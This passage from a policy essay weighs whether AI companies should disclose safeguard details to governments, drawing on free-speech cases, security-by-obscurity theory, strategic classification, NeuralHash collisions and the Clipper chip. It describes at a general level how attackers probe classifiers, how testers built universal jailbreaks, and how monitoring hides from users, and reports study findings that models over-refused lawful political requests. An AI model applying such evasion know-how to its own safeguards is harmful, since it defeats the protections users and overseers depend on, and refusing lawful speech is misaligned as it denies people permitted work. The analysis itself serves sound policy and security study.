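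Her second letter, three weeks later, is more useful for judging what disclosure might add. In *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Senator Blackburn's office summarises Google's reply as saying that hallucinations are unavoidable and that taking Gemma off AI Studio was enough. Blackburn answered that developers already had copies, which was true. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main model, didn't invent any crimes when asked the same question. She concluded that Google knew how to build the safeguard and had chosen to release Gemma without it. She now wanted the company to shut its models down until it could control them.

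Blackburn compared Gemma and Gemini just by typing a question into each. An official with the rule text and test results for every product could make the same comparison on any subject, and could tell a company that if it blocks an answer in one product, it is choosing to allow that answer in another. That argument is reasonable for libel, but an official could use it just as easily against an unflattering summary of their own record.

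But the episode also weakens the objection. Google withdrew Gemma from the site six days before its answers were due, so the pressure worked before the company had disclosed anything. Any official with an account can read a system's outputs and complain about them. Keeping the rules secret doesn't prevent that, though it does make officials' demands less exact and compliance harder to check.

### Changing the rules before anyone asks

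Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has developed the fourth premise in the most detail, though he writes about online platforms rather than AI companies. In *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (Goldman, 2022) and *Zauderer and Compelled Editorial Transparency* (Goldman, 2023), he argues that laws forcing platforms to disclose how they moderate have much the same effect as laws telling them what to remove.

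The laws he has in mind require platforms to disclose their standards, their reasons for particular decisions, statistics about those decisions, and the source data behind them. The nearest equivalents for an AI company would be its refusal policy, its explanation of why the system refused a request, its error rates, and its test questions or logs.

Lawmakers show a platform what they care about by choosing what it must report. To check that the report is accurate, officials need to investigate the platform's decisions about what to publish, often using the source data. An official who dislikes a decision can start such an investigation and call it a check on accuracy. The platform can foresee this, so it makes decisions it will be comfortable reporting. A court might later stop the investigation, but Goldman points out that by then the platform has already changed what it publishes.

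Goldman thinks neutral wording doesn't solve the problem. A law that covers all of a platform's moderation exposes more lawful speech to this pressure than a law about one topic, and a partisan official can pick out the most embarrassing figures. The danger can come from either party. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, describes the move from the Biden to the Trump administration as largely replacing "one set of speech regulators with another".

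Goldman's main example is Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, who demanded information from Twitter about how it moderated content after the company banned Donald Trump. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Texas v. Silicon Valley*, notes that Paxton himself gave the ban as part of his reason. Twitter's lawyers told a court that employees would now hesitate to write anything down about moderation, because Paxton had already demanded whatever they wrote. That was one side's claim in a lawsuit, but it plausibly describes how people behave when a hostile official may read their notes. Such fear could also harm safety, since engineers who are afraid to write down a weakness are less likely to get it fixed.

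Goldman accepts that disclosure laws change products in other industries. If a label embarrasses a soda maker into using less sugar, nobody's speech suffers. He thinks platforms are different because their product is speech. AI safeguards seem to include some that resemble the soda case and some that resemble speech. A classifier that blocks instructions for growing a virus is more like a soda recipe, and few people would mind if the prospect of inspection made a company test it more thoroughly. A rule about what the system will say on an election is more like an editorial decision. A government could ask only about the first kind, but officials would still decide what counts as dangerous. For that reason, *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns against vague powers that a more illiberal government could inherit.

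Inspecting a company's safeguards can expose its users as well as its rules. Monitoring is a safeguard, and the best evidence of whether it works is users' conversations. An official checking how a company monitors for political manipulation might well ask to see the conversations it had flagged. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a US child-safety case in which investigators set out to identify a ChatGPT user from the prompts that person had typed. The request was suitably narrow, but the same technique could identify everyone who had asked a chatbot for help with a protest.

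Other free-speech scholars disagree with Goldman about how far the argument goes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *One More Thing About Herbert v. Lando* suggests that a transparency law's constitutionality probably depends on how much it burdens speech and whether the government has a good reason for it. By that standard, a demand for the error rates of a nerve-agent classifier would be much easier to defend than a demand for everything a company's staff had written about elections. The institute's *Six Things About Jawboning* adds that officials should be able to yell at platforms without violating the First Amendment, because governments and platforms can learn from each other. Most voters would want an official to tell a company that its system helps people make nerve agents.

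Supporters of inspection can also argue that keeping officials away from the rules doesn't make them neutral, because the company that writes them has its own commercial and political interests. This seems right, but it doesn't show that companies will resist when officials pressure them. Goldman's claim that companies give in before officials ask is hard to test, because when a company changes a rule unasked, there is no request to find.

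### Publishing the rules and the requests

Supporters of what might be called the publicity view share the fear of official pressure but want a different remedy.

1. People can't object to a rule, or to a government's attempt to change it, unless they know about it.
2. When only the company and the government know, both have reasons to keep quiet: the company avoids a public fight, and the official avoids a lawsuit.
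3. If companies publish their rules, outsiders can compare them with what the systems actually do.
4. If governments and companies publish what officials ask for, outsiders can also see who wanted a rule changed.
5. So both should publish, and as little as possible should pass between them in secret.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) shows some of what outsiders can and can't currently find out. The Board reviews moderation decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. Its study tested ten AI models with requests from a user in Australia, including for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and their leaders. The models refused 34% of the time when the target was in one of five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and 14% of the time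 when it was in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain or the United States. Someone in Australia can lawfully protest against any of these governments.

The averages combine models that differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 16% of the others, while GPT-5.2 refused 24% and 23%. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts but produced none against Xi Jinping in five attempts. One of its refusals cited a rule against such flyers for any political leader.

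Nobody outside the companies knows whether a government asked for any of this. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause, which might be the training data, later training, or a company's caution about legal risk. It also warns that a model's stated reason for refusing isn't reliable. The results for Taiwan are evidence against explaining the refusals by official pressure alone, because Taiwan protects political speech well yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Perhaps some models had just learnt to treat the subject as delicate.

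The Board wants companies to explain publicly how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers, at every stage from training to use. It also wants them to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with human rights law. When a legal restriction blocks or changes an answer, the Board says the company should tell the user which country's law requires this.

### What sixteen agencies answered

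The Board also tried asking governments directly. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, describes the freedom of information requests that it sent to 16 agencies in five countries. Asare-Kyei is a member of the Board. It looked for countries that often ask social media companies to remove posts or hand over user data, and then chose among those with workable information laws. The requests asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to do any of four things:

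- obtain users' prompts, or aggregate data about them;
- obtain the answers that models gave to users;
- get a model to produce, or not produce, specific information;
- get a model to promote or avoid particular opinions, perspectives or factual claims.

The Board also asked for the legal basis or policy behind any such contact, and for data and examples.

| Country | Agency | Answer |
|---|---|---|
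| Brazil | Supreme Federal Court, Federal Police, data protection agency, justice ministry, presidential communications office, federal prosecutors | No such information, or no relevant policy |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | No such information, or no relevant policy |
| India | Ministries of electronics and IT, home affairs, and information and broadcasting | No such information, or no relevant policy |
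| India | Election Commission | Refused, citing commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property; upheld its refusal on appeal |
| South Africa | Department of Communications and Digital Technologies | No formal response |
| United Kingdom | Home Office, Ofcom (the communications regulator) | No such information, or no relevant policy |
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Too costly to answer; no reply after the Board narrowed its request |
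| United Kingdom | Metropolitan Police | No relevant policy; would neither confirm nor deny the rest, citing national security and crime prevention among other grounds |

Asare-Kyei says that the agencies declined all the requests, which slightly overstates what happened. Twelve of the sixteen said that they had no such information or no relevant policy, and some of them may never have contacted an AI company. But these laws cover only what an agency has on record, so if an official phoned a company and took no notes, there would be nothing to release. The Indian Election Commission cited exemptions such as trade secrets, which suggests that it has relevant records, though its staff may have cited the exemptions without checking. The requests are good evidence that the public can't find out how much pressure there is, but they do little to show that there is a lot.

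None of the questions covered whether an agency had requested details of a company's safeguards, which is also the kind of contact that matters most for private disclosure. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science department on the list, has seen a great deal of such material, yet the department could perhaps have truthfully answered "no" to all four questions.

### What the company reports leave out

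Company reports do little to fill the gap. Anthropic reports in its *Transparency Hub* (2026) that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Its *Government Requests Report* covers requests for user data from police and other government bodies, and states that the company tells affected users unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. Asare-Kyei notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both count the requests for prompts and answers, the requests they complied with, and the accounts affected. OpenAI also publishes a policy on government requests to remove or restrict content, under which it considers the effect on human rights and may inform users.

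Published counts of government requests for user data mostly omit what officials wanted and why. A reader can find out roughly how often governments asked about users, but not whether a ministry asked a company to change its model's answer about an election. Requests to see a classifier's test questions or to add a topic to the list of refusals wouldn't appear in the counts at all, because they aren't requests for user data.

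### Making officials report themselves

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group where Mchangama is a senior fellow, would put the duty to disclose on officials instead of companies. FIRE's draft *Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act* (2024) would require the White House budget office to post online, within 72 hours, certain federal communications with platforms. Each entry would give the agency, the date, the platform, and a description or copy of the content concerned.

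FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* applies the proposal to chatbots. Its example is Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, who threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A federal law wouldn't have covered Bailey, a state official, so FIRE suggests that states pass similar laws.

This proposal avoids Goldman's objection to governments forcing publishers to explain themselves, because here the government has to explain itself. Governments may be reluctant, though. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the state to disclose its own algorithmic systems. Using an algorithm is different from pressuring a company, but the figure suggests that governments would rather have others be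 transparent than be transparent themselves.

The security objection applies here too, because attackers can read anything that is published. Suppose a government tester tells a company that a certain cipher gets requests for malware past its classifier. If officials had to publish that message in full within 72 hours, they might release a working jailbreak before the company had fixed the flaw. A rule for AI would need a delay or an exemption for such reports, and officials could then try to mislabel other messages as security matters.

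Companies can avoid helping attackers by publishing only general descriptions of their safeguards, but these are of little use to other readers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which European law requires, describes its approach as proactive detection combined with reports from users. That description could fit a good system or a bad one. Vague rules can also do harm. Greene and Shapiro, in *That Violates My Policies*, cite earlier research in which vague rules on chatbots often led to undue restrictions on speech.

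Goldman's argument also applies to forced publication, since the platform laws he criticises mostly require companies to publish. An official can use public rules as a list of things to complain about, without needing a confidential file. Thompson (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that a uniform standard would show that platforms make most moderation decisions in good faith, and so would somewhat weaken political attacks on them. That might persuade a fair-minded critic, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Paxton, who objected to a decision that was already public.

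The Gemma episode is also awkward for the publicity view. Blackburn made her demand in a televised hearing and a public letter, and after Google acted, she posted online that it had done so following her demand. An official who expects voters to approve has good reason to apply pressure publicly. Publicity probably does more to restrain demands that officials would be embarrassed to defend. It also lets people respond, as Mchangama did, which nobody could have done if Blackburn had made her demand in a private phone call.

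### Four questions of fact

Much of this disagreement would shrink if people agreed on four questions.

The security objection to publishing safeguards assumes that secrecy protects them. If attackers can learn most of what they need by trying prompts, that assumption fails and publishing does much less harm. Whether secrecy helps may well differ between a refusal policy and a set of classifier weights.

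The security objection holds only if governments leak, lose or misuse sensitive technical material often enough that the harm outweighs the benefit of their help in fixing flaws. Governments have long held encryption keys and details of unpublished software flaws, so their record can be examined.

**Does disclosure lead to government control?** Officials can clearly press a company without seeing its rules, so the civil-liberties objection depends on whether seeing them makes the pressure more frequent, more precise or harder to resist. China's filing system for chatbots, the American government's dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5, and the laws on platform moderation all bear on whether it does.

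An inspector might be able to test a safeguard thoroughly without keeping a copy of it or gaining any say over how an AI answers political questions. If so, governments could check companies' claims while leaving much less for thieves to steal or censors to exploit. If a useful check requires the full details, governments will have to choose between leaving those claims unchecked and accepting a greater risk of theft and censorship.

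## How much knowing a safeguard helps someone evade it

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and usually take it to mean that a cipher should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Most civilian encryption follows the principle. For example, anyone can look up how the ciphers that protect online banking work, but a thief still needs the key to read a customer's messages.

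If AI safeguards worked this way, companies could show them to any government, or publish them, without helping attackers. But a safety classifier doesn't fit the principle neatly because it has no key, meaning no small secret part that a company could withhold while revealing the rest.

*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than algorithms. People can use different keys in different places and change them often, so a lost key exposes little. And if a computer picks the key at random, the key's owner can calculate how much work an attacker would need to guess it. A classifier is harder to change because the company has to retrain it, and nobody can calculate how many attempts an attacker will need to find a harmful request that gets through. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible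 to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

The post also notes that armed forces keep their methods secret when they have no alternative. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, so it hides the route. AI companies are in much the same position, but they can still follow a looser version of Kerckhoffs's advice by relying on the secrets that are easiest to replace. They can change thresholds quickly. Replacing a classifier takes longer, though perhaps not as long as one might expect. After the US government acted over a bypass of Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic had a retrained classifier ready by the end of the month, although it blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

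Cryptographers deliberately assume a very capable opponent. The mathematician Claude Shannon's maxim was "the enemy knows the system", and according to *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, modern cryptographers tacitly go further and assume that if a way to break a system exists, an attacker will find it. The paper questions whether real attackers are that good. The assumption is practical in cryptography because some ciphers are strong enough to withstand such an attacker. No known classifier is that strong, so for AI it matters what real attackers can find out and how much effort that takes.

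### Pits and cameras

The law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. He argued that disclosure can help both attackers and defenders, and that each effect may be large or small, which gives four cases. Each case has a plausible counterpart in AI, though Swire wasn't writing about AI.

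| | Disclosure helps defenders a little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **It helps attackers a little** | Public domain: a list of the topics a system refuses | Open source: overall error rates, with the method behind them |
| **It helps attackers a lot** | Military: classifier weights, sent to an agency with no one able to test them | Information sharing: a list of unfixed flaws, sent to testers who can help fix them |

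Swire concludes that openness helps defenders most when many people must each protect themselves and nobody can inform them without also informing attackers. A flaw in a popular email program is an example, because millions of users must install the fix. An AI company that runs its classifier on its own computers can fix it for everyone at once, so one of the main reasons for publishing software flaws doesn't apply. The case for disclosure then depends on whether outsiders find flaws that the company would have missed.

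How much attackers gain from knowing about a safeguard depends largely on what they could learn by trying to get past it. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but the others see where he fell and walk round it. Computer attackers can easily try thousands of times and tell each other what worked, so they soon find a hidden trap. But a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera every night without learning that it is there.

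AI safeguards include both kinds. A classifier is like the pit. The user learns at once that a request has failed (Fable 5 displays a notice), so a patient attacker could work out roughly where the line is through repeated attempts, without any leaked document. Monitoring after the conversation is more like the camera. If the company bans an account, the attacker knows that something gave them away but not what it was. So attackers would probably learn more from a leak about how a company monitors its users than from leaked refusal rules, which they could roughly work out for themselves.

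Defenders can also try to make every attack resemble a first attack. Swire suggests filling in old pits and digging new ones at random. An AI company can similarly retrain its classifiers, and it can make repeated attempts harder by banning accounts, provided attackers can't easily open new ones.

It is hard to say how quickly attackers learn in practice, as Swire conceded in a comment to the security writer Adam Shostack, who had criticised the 2004 article. For the earlier draft, Swire had interviewed network security experts, who said that knowledge often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed someone else's script and got stuck if one step failed. A company could therefore benefit from keeping a flaw secret for a few weeks while it prepared a fix. This may be less true now. The government testers who examined Anthropic's classifiers built a program that improved attacks automatically,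 and someone with such a program doesn't need to understand why a step failed.

### What it costs to change a request

An attacker who knows a rule exactly must still act to evade it, which may take a lot of money or effort. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other then decides whether to change the information the rule uses.

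The rule *f* equals 1 when it accepts an input and −1 when it rejects one, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing an input *x* into *y*. A person who starts at *x* chooses the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises *f* by 2, so a rejected person changes their input only if they can reach an accepted one at a cost of less than 2. The designer wants a rule that still gives the right answer about people's original inputs after everyone has made this choice.

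In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Suppose a place is worth $1,000 to a family and a book costs $5, so a family will buy up to 200 books to get in. The school can still select families who originally had more than 100 books by demanding 300. A family that started with 90 would have to spend $1,050, which is more than the place is worth. But a family that started with 120 must now spend $900 on 180 unwanted books to get a place it should have had anyway.

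The safety margin on Fable 5 works in a similar way, because making a harmful request look slightly more innocent usually isn't enough to get it through. Like the family with 120 books, honest programmers are worse off because of this margin.

A margin helps only if crossing it is hard for attackers. A filter that blocks any request containing a word on a list is nearly useless against anyone who has read the list, because they can easily use other words. A rule is harder to evade if it depends on something attackers can't change without giving up part of what they want. For example, a spammer can remove a link to malware from a message, but then the message won't lead anyone to the malware. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one, even when people gamed it only a little and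 even when the estimates of how hard changes would be were partly wrong.

Some AI safeguards rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change. A classifier that judges what an answer would enable someone to do is harder to evade than a word list, because the attacker still needs an answer that helps with the attack. Checks on who is asking can be even harder to evade. If a company loosens its limits only for security researchers with an employer and a record of published work, a criminal who reads those conditions mostly learns which credentials they lack.

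The theory is less encouraging about language in general. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design a nearly optimal rule when costs have a fairly simple structure, as with the books, where the cost of a change is roughly the difference between the values of two states. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. A company that filters language also has to guess how much effort each rewording takes, because there are countless ways to rephrase a request. People also differ in how much they gain from evading a filter, so a foreign intelligence service may spend months on a problem that a bored teenager would abandon after an hour.

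Hardt and colleagues nevertheless say that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. They allow that secrecy may turn out to be necessary for some problems.

### Whether companies exaggerate the threat

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg say they think organisations appeal to the risk of gaming far too readily, and they call the threat "overstated" when people use it as a blanket argument against disclosure. Many of the things algorithms consider are difficult or impossible to change. A short person can't become taller after learning that an employer prefers tall shelf-stackers. Police might look for drug couriers by checking who buys last-minute plane tickets with cash, and a smuggler who knew this could book two weeks ahead with a credit card.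 But smugglers presumably pay cash for a reason, so changing the habit would make smuggling harder or riskier.

People may also respond to a rule by doing what its designers hoped for. Someone who learns that lenders care about late payments may start to pay on time and so become a better borrower.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, set out four conditions that must all be met before a disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming:

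1. The rule measures what its designer cares about imperfectly enough to leave some room for manoeuvre.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves how they look to the rule without making them any more deserving.

Loan applicants and job candidates often fail to meet the second or third condition, because the algorithm looks at facts about their lives. Users of an AI system write the whole input themselves and can rewrite it in seconds. A reworded request for malware is still a request for malware, so the fourth condition also holds. Cofone and Strandburg's scepticism is therefore persuasive about account controls that rely on someone's history or profession, but much less so about classifiers that read text. Their framework does cover generative AI, as they say, but here it often supports the company's side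 of the argument.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that a rule with few errors is usually hard to game, because it must be closely connected to what it is meant to measure. They make an exception where that connection is unusually fragile, but fragile connections are fairly common in classifiers. A classifier can be right about 99.9% of ordinary requests and still fail on a strange one that no ordinary person would write, which is the kind an attacker looks for. A low error rate on normal traffic is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier's details are safe to reveal.

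The 2026 paper is more useful for deciding whether to believe a company that says it needs secrecy. It treats companies as agents who are supposed to serve the public but may use secrecy to hide careless or self-serving work. Swire had a similar worry, and expected government agencies and companies with market power to hide more than is good for society. Cofone and Strandburg suggest looking at a system's mistakes. If it accepts many people it should reject and its owner still cites gaming as a reason for secrecy, something is probably wrong. The owner's claim is more credible if the system rejects many people it should accept but accepts few it should reject, because the owner has evidently tried to avoid the kind of mistake that gaming causes.

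At launch, Fable 5 seemed to fit the more credible pattern, since Anthropic accepted many wrongful blocks to miss fewer harmful requests. But those wrongful blocks also mean that many honest users would benefit from knowing the rules. A programmer who knew them could rephrase a legitimate request that was blocked and get an answer. Cofone and Strandburg call this "strategic error correction" and count it as a benefit of disclosure.

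Cofone and Strandburg would generally require companies to disclose the error rates of systems that make socially important decisions, because they think these rates raise no legitimate worry about gaming. This seems right for overall figures, but a detailed breakdown by subject or type of attack is riskier because it shows an attacker where to start. For more sensitive details, Cofone and Strandburg suggest independent auditors or an expert agency. They accept that a secret rule is sometimes the best society can do, when a rule that people couldn't game would be too difficult or expensive to build.

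### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse on its customers' devices. It used a program called NeuralHash to turn each picture into a short code, or hash, which Apple would compare with the hashes of known abuse images. The hash was supposed to stay the same when somebody resized or compressed the picture, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes.

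Later that month, a user named Asuhariet Ygvar announced that a version of NeuralHash was already in iOS 14.3, which Apple had released before it announced the plan. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reports that Ygvar found it in hidden parts of the software and rebuilt it as a working program that anyone could test with their own images. According to OSNews, he also published instructions for extracting the original files.

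*NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes a report that somebody claimed to have made a collision, meaning two different images with the same code, hours after Ygvar published a copy of NeuralHash. OSNews names the person as Cory Cornelius. Sources disagree about whether Ygvar published the copy on a Tuesday or a Wednesday, but Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reported the collision on Wednesday, 18 August, so outsiders took about a day at most to get from the published copy to a false match.

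Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that the company wouldn't use it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too, but agreed that Apple might change the program before switching the system on. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that an attacker would also have needed the secret codes of real abuse images to make an innocent picture match. They would have needed more than 30 such pictures, and a human reviewer would still have seen that the pictures were innocent. Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought the worst an attacker could do was "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple built a filter. Apple later dropped the plan, so nobody found out whether these defences would have worked.

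The false matches are evidence about false alarms, not about hiding abuse images from the system. But the case shows how quickly secrecy can stop protecting a classifier once people have a copy. They could test as many images as they liked without risking an account or being watched by the company. Apple had put a version on its customers' phones, which made it hard to keep secret. An AI company that runs its classifier on its own computers doesn't have this problem unless it gives the weights to someone else.

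Bruce Schneier complained that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole". That seems a little harsh, because an attacker would still have faced other defences. The list of codes was also secret, but the requirement for 30 matches and the human review didn't depend on secrecy. An AI company can withstand the exposure of one safeguard's details if it has several layers like these, but not if it relies on a single classifier.

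### What testers with different access found

The ideal experiment on AI safeguards would give equally skilled teams different amounts of information about the same safeguard and count the ways each team found to evade it. None of the reports described here from developers and government testers in 2025 and 2026 does this. They describe different people attacking different safeguards, so any comparison between them is rough.

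The testers with the most access got the most serious results. CAISI and UK AISI, who had access to unprotected models, classifier scores and a list of known weaknesses, built universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's earlier safeguards.

The published results for Fable 5 are much milder. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had got past its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether they had more than ordinary access. The model found several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own older and less capable ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. As of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though expert testers were still trying.

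These reports show that outsiders can find small gaps very quickly and that well-informed testers can find large ones, but not how many of the large ones the same testers would have found without inside information. Other differences could also explain why one jailbreak was minor and another universal. Fable 5 had newer safeguards with a much larger margin, and the public could use it for only three days before Anthropic suspended it.

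The results also suggest that the damage from a leak depends on what the safeguard blocks. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. Leaked details of a safeguard could make a jailbreak easier to find, and perhaps broader, but they can't make the model's answer more useful than what other models already provide. The Amazon researchers' result would score very low for how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, even if everybody knew how to repeat it.

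### How likely a leak can be before sharing backfires

An invented example puts numbers on the trade-off. A safeguard has 100 flaws, and attackers working without help would find 10% of them, or 10 flaws. The company gives the details to government reviewers, who help it fix 40. That leaves 60. If the details stay secret, attackers find 10% of those, which is 6. If the details leak, attackers find 50%, which is 30. Write *p* for the chance of a leak. The number of flaws that attackers can be expected to find is then

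6(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 6 + 24*p*.

The expected number is lower than the original 10 only if *p* is below 4/24, or about 17%. If the reviewers help to fix only 10 flaws, 90 remain, the expected number becomes 9 + 36*p*, and the limit falls to 1/36, or about 3%. So it makes sense to show sensitive information to a government that can't find many flaws only if that government is extremely good at keeping secrets.

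The other numbers matter just as much.

| Share attackers find unaided | Share they find after a leak | Flaws fixed (of 100) | Sharing helps if the chance of a leak is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40 | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 3% |
| 10% | 20% | 40 | 67% |
| 30% | 50% | 40 | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 40 | 1% |

If attackers can find 30% of the flaws by themselves, sharing helps unless a leak is certain, because the repairs are worth much more than the secrecy. Swire's trespassers, who can walk up the path as often as they like, are in this situation. If attackers can find only 1% by themselves, secrecy is working very well and the company has a lot to lose by sharing. The row where a leak raises the attackers' share to only 20% could represent a company that described its rules but withheld the classifier.

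At the illustrative 2% annual risk per holder used earlier, one government would have about a 6% chance of losing the details over three years. Sharing with it would be worthwhile if it helped to fix 40 flaws, but not if it helped to fix only 10. With ten governments, the chance of at least one leak would rise to about 45%, which is far too high to justify sharing for either 10 or 40 fixes. The additional reviewers would have to find many more flaws. The real chance depends on how well states have kept comparable secrets.

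Reviewers could also test the safeguard without seeing its details, an option the example leaves out. Suppose this helped fix 30 flaws instead of 40. Attackers would then find 10% of the remaining 70, or 7, and the government would hold no details that could leak. Handing over the details would let attackers find fewer flaws on average only if 6 + 24*p* is less than 7, so *p*, the chance of a leak, must be below about 4%, not 17%. A government that wants the details should therefore be able to say what they would help it find that testing alone would miss.

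The calculation also counts all flaws equally, although one universal jailbreak may matter more than 50 minor ones, and it leaves out what the company does after a leak. If the company finds out quickly, it can retrain the classifier, which makes much of what the attackers learned out of date. But it may not find out. When Swire announced his 2004 article on a security mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected that it treated computer security too much like physical security, and asked, "Do you know if I stole your chair today?" People soon notice that a chair is missing, but copying a government's file leaves the original in place, so the company may keep using the same classifier for months without knowing that attackers have its details.

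## Whether governments keep secrets: encryption and software flaws

In the invented example of a safeguard with 100 flaws, showing the details to reviewers who fix 40 of the flaws does more good than harm only if the chance of a leak is below about 17%. Nobody knows the real chance, because governments have held details of AI safeguards for only a few years. But they have held wiretapping keys, unpublished software flaws and companies' source code for decades, and some of those secrets have leaked.

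### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt phone calls and data but let the police decrypt them. It relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the chip worked and why it failed. When Clipper was proposed, Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T, the only company that built a full product around the scheme.

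Each chip had a permanent "unit key". When two chips began a conversation, they encrypted it with a temporary 80-bit session key and sent along a 128-bit block for the police. The block contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits) that let the other chip test whether the block was valid. Police who had recorded the call would open the block, read the serial number, and take it to two escrow agencies. Each agency held one share of the unit key *U*, and the police combined them:

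*U* = *A* ⊕ *B*,

where ⊕ compares the two shares bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the shares are random, a thief who steals only one of them learns nothing about *U*.

No theft of the escrowed keys ever came to light, though so few people used Clipper that there was little to steal. The weakness was in the checksum. A receiving chip didn't know the other chip's unit key, so it couldn't check the serial number or the encrypted session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which would take about that many attempts on average, and then talk over strong encryption with a block that was useless to the police.

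Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a test card from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, which had designed the system and kept most of it classified. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes the flaw. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that "the government's basic design objective for key escrow technology was met". That was true for people who used the chip as intended, but criminals had good reason not to use it that way. The government had abandoned Clipper by 1998.

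Clipper is weak evidence about leaks, but better evidence that a secret design can hide a simple mistake from everyone except the few people allowed to see it, which supports letting outsiders examine AI safeguards. One small leak did occur when somebody sent a draft of Blaze's paper to *The New York Times*. Blaze had shown the draft only to a few colleagues and his contacts at the NSA, and he never found out who sent it.

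### Ways in for the police

In 2015 American and British officials again wanted guaranteed access to encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report by 15 security experts including Blaze, gave three main reasons against it.

First, guaranteed access would put old messages at risk. Well-designed systems delete each key after use so that someone who breaks in later can't read past conversations, but guaranteed access requires somebody to keep the keys or a way to recover them. Second, it would add complexity. ESJ's *Experts Say Government Surveillance Backdoors Actually Make Things Worse* (2015) summarises the argument: the internet connects so many apps and services that new access requirements would probably create flaws that are hard to detect. Third, a store of keys to many people's data would attract the best attackers. The report concludes, in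 a passage the Internet Society reproduces, that such access would "open doors through which criminals and malicious nation-states can attack" the people the police are trying to protect.

The third reason applies just as well to an agency that holds several AI companies' classifiers. The second applies if officials get a permanent connection to a company's systems, but not if they get just a document. The first hardly applies.

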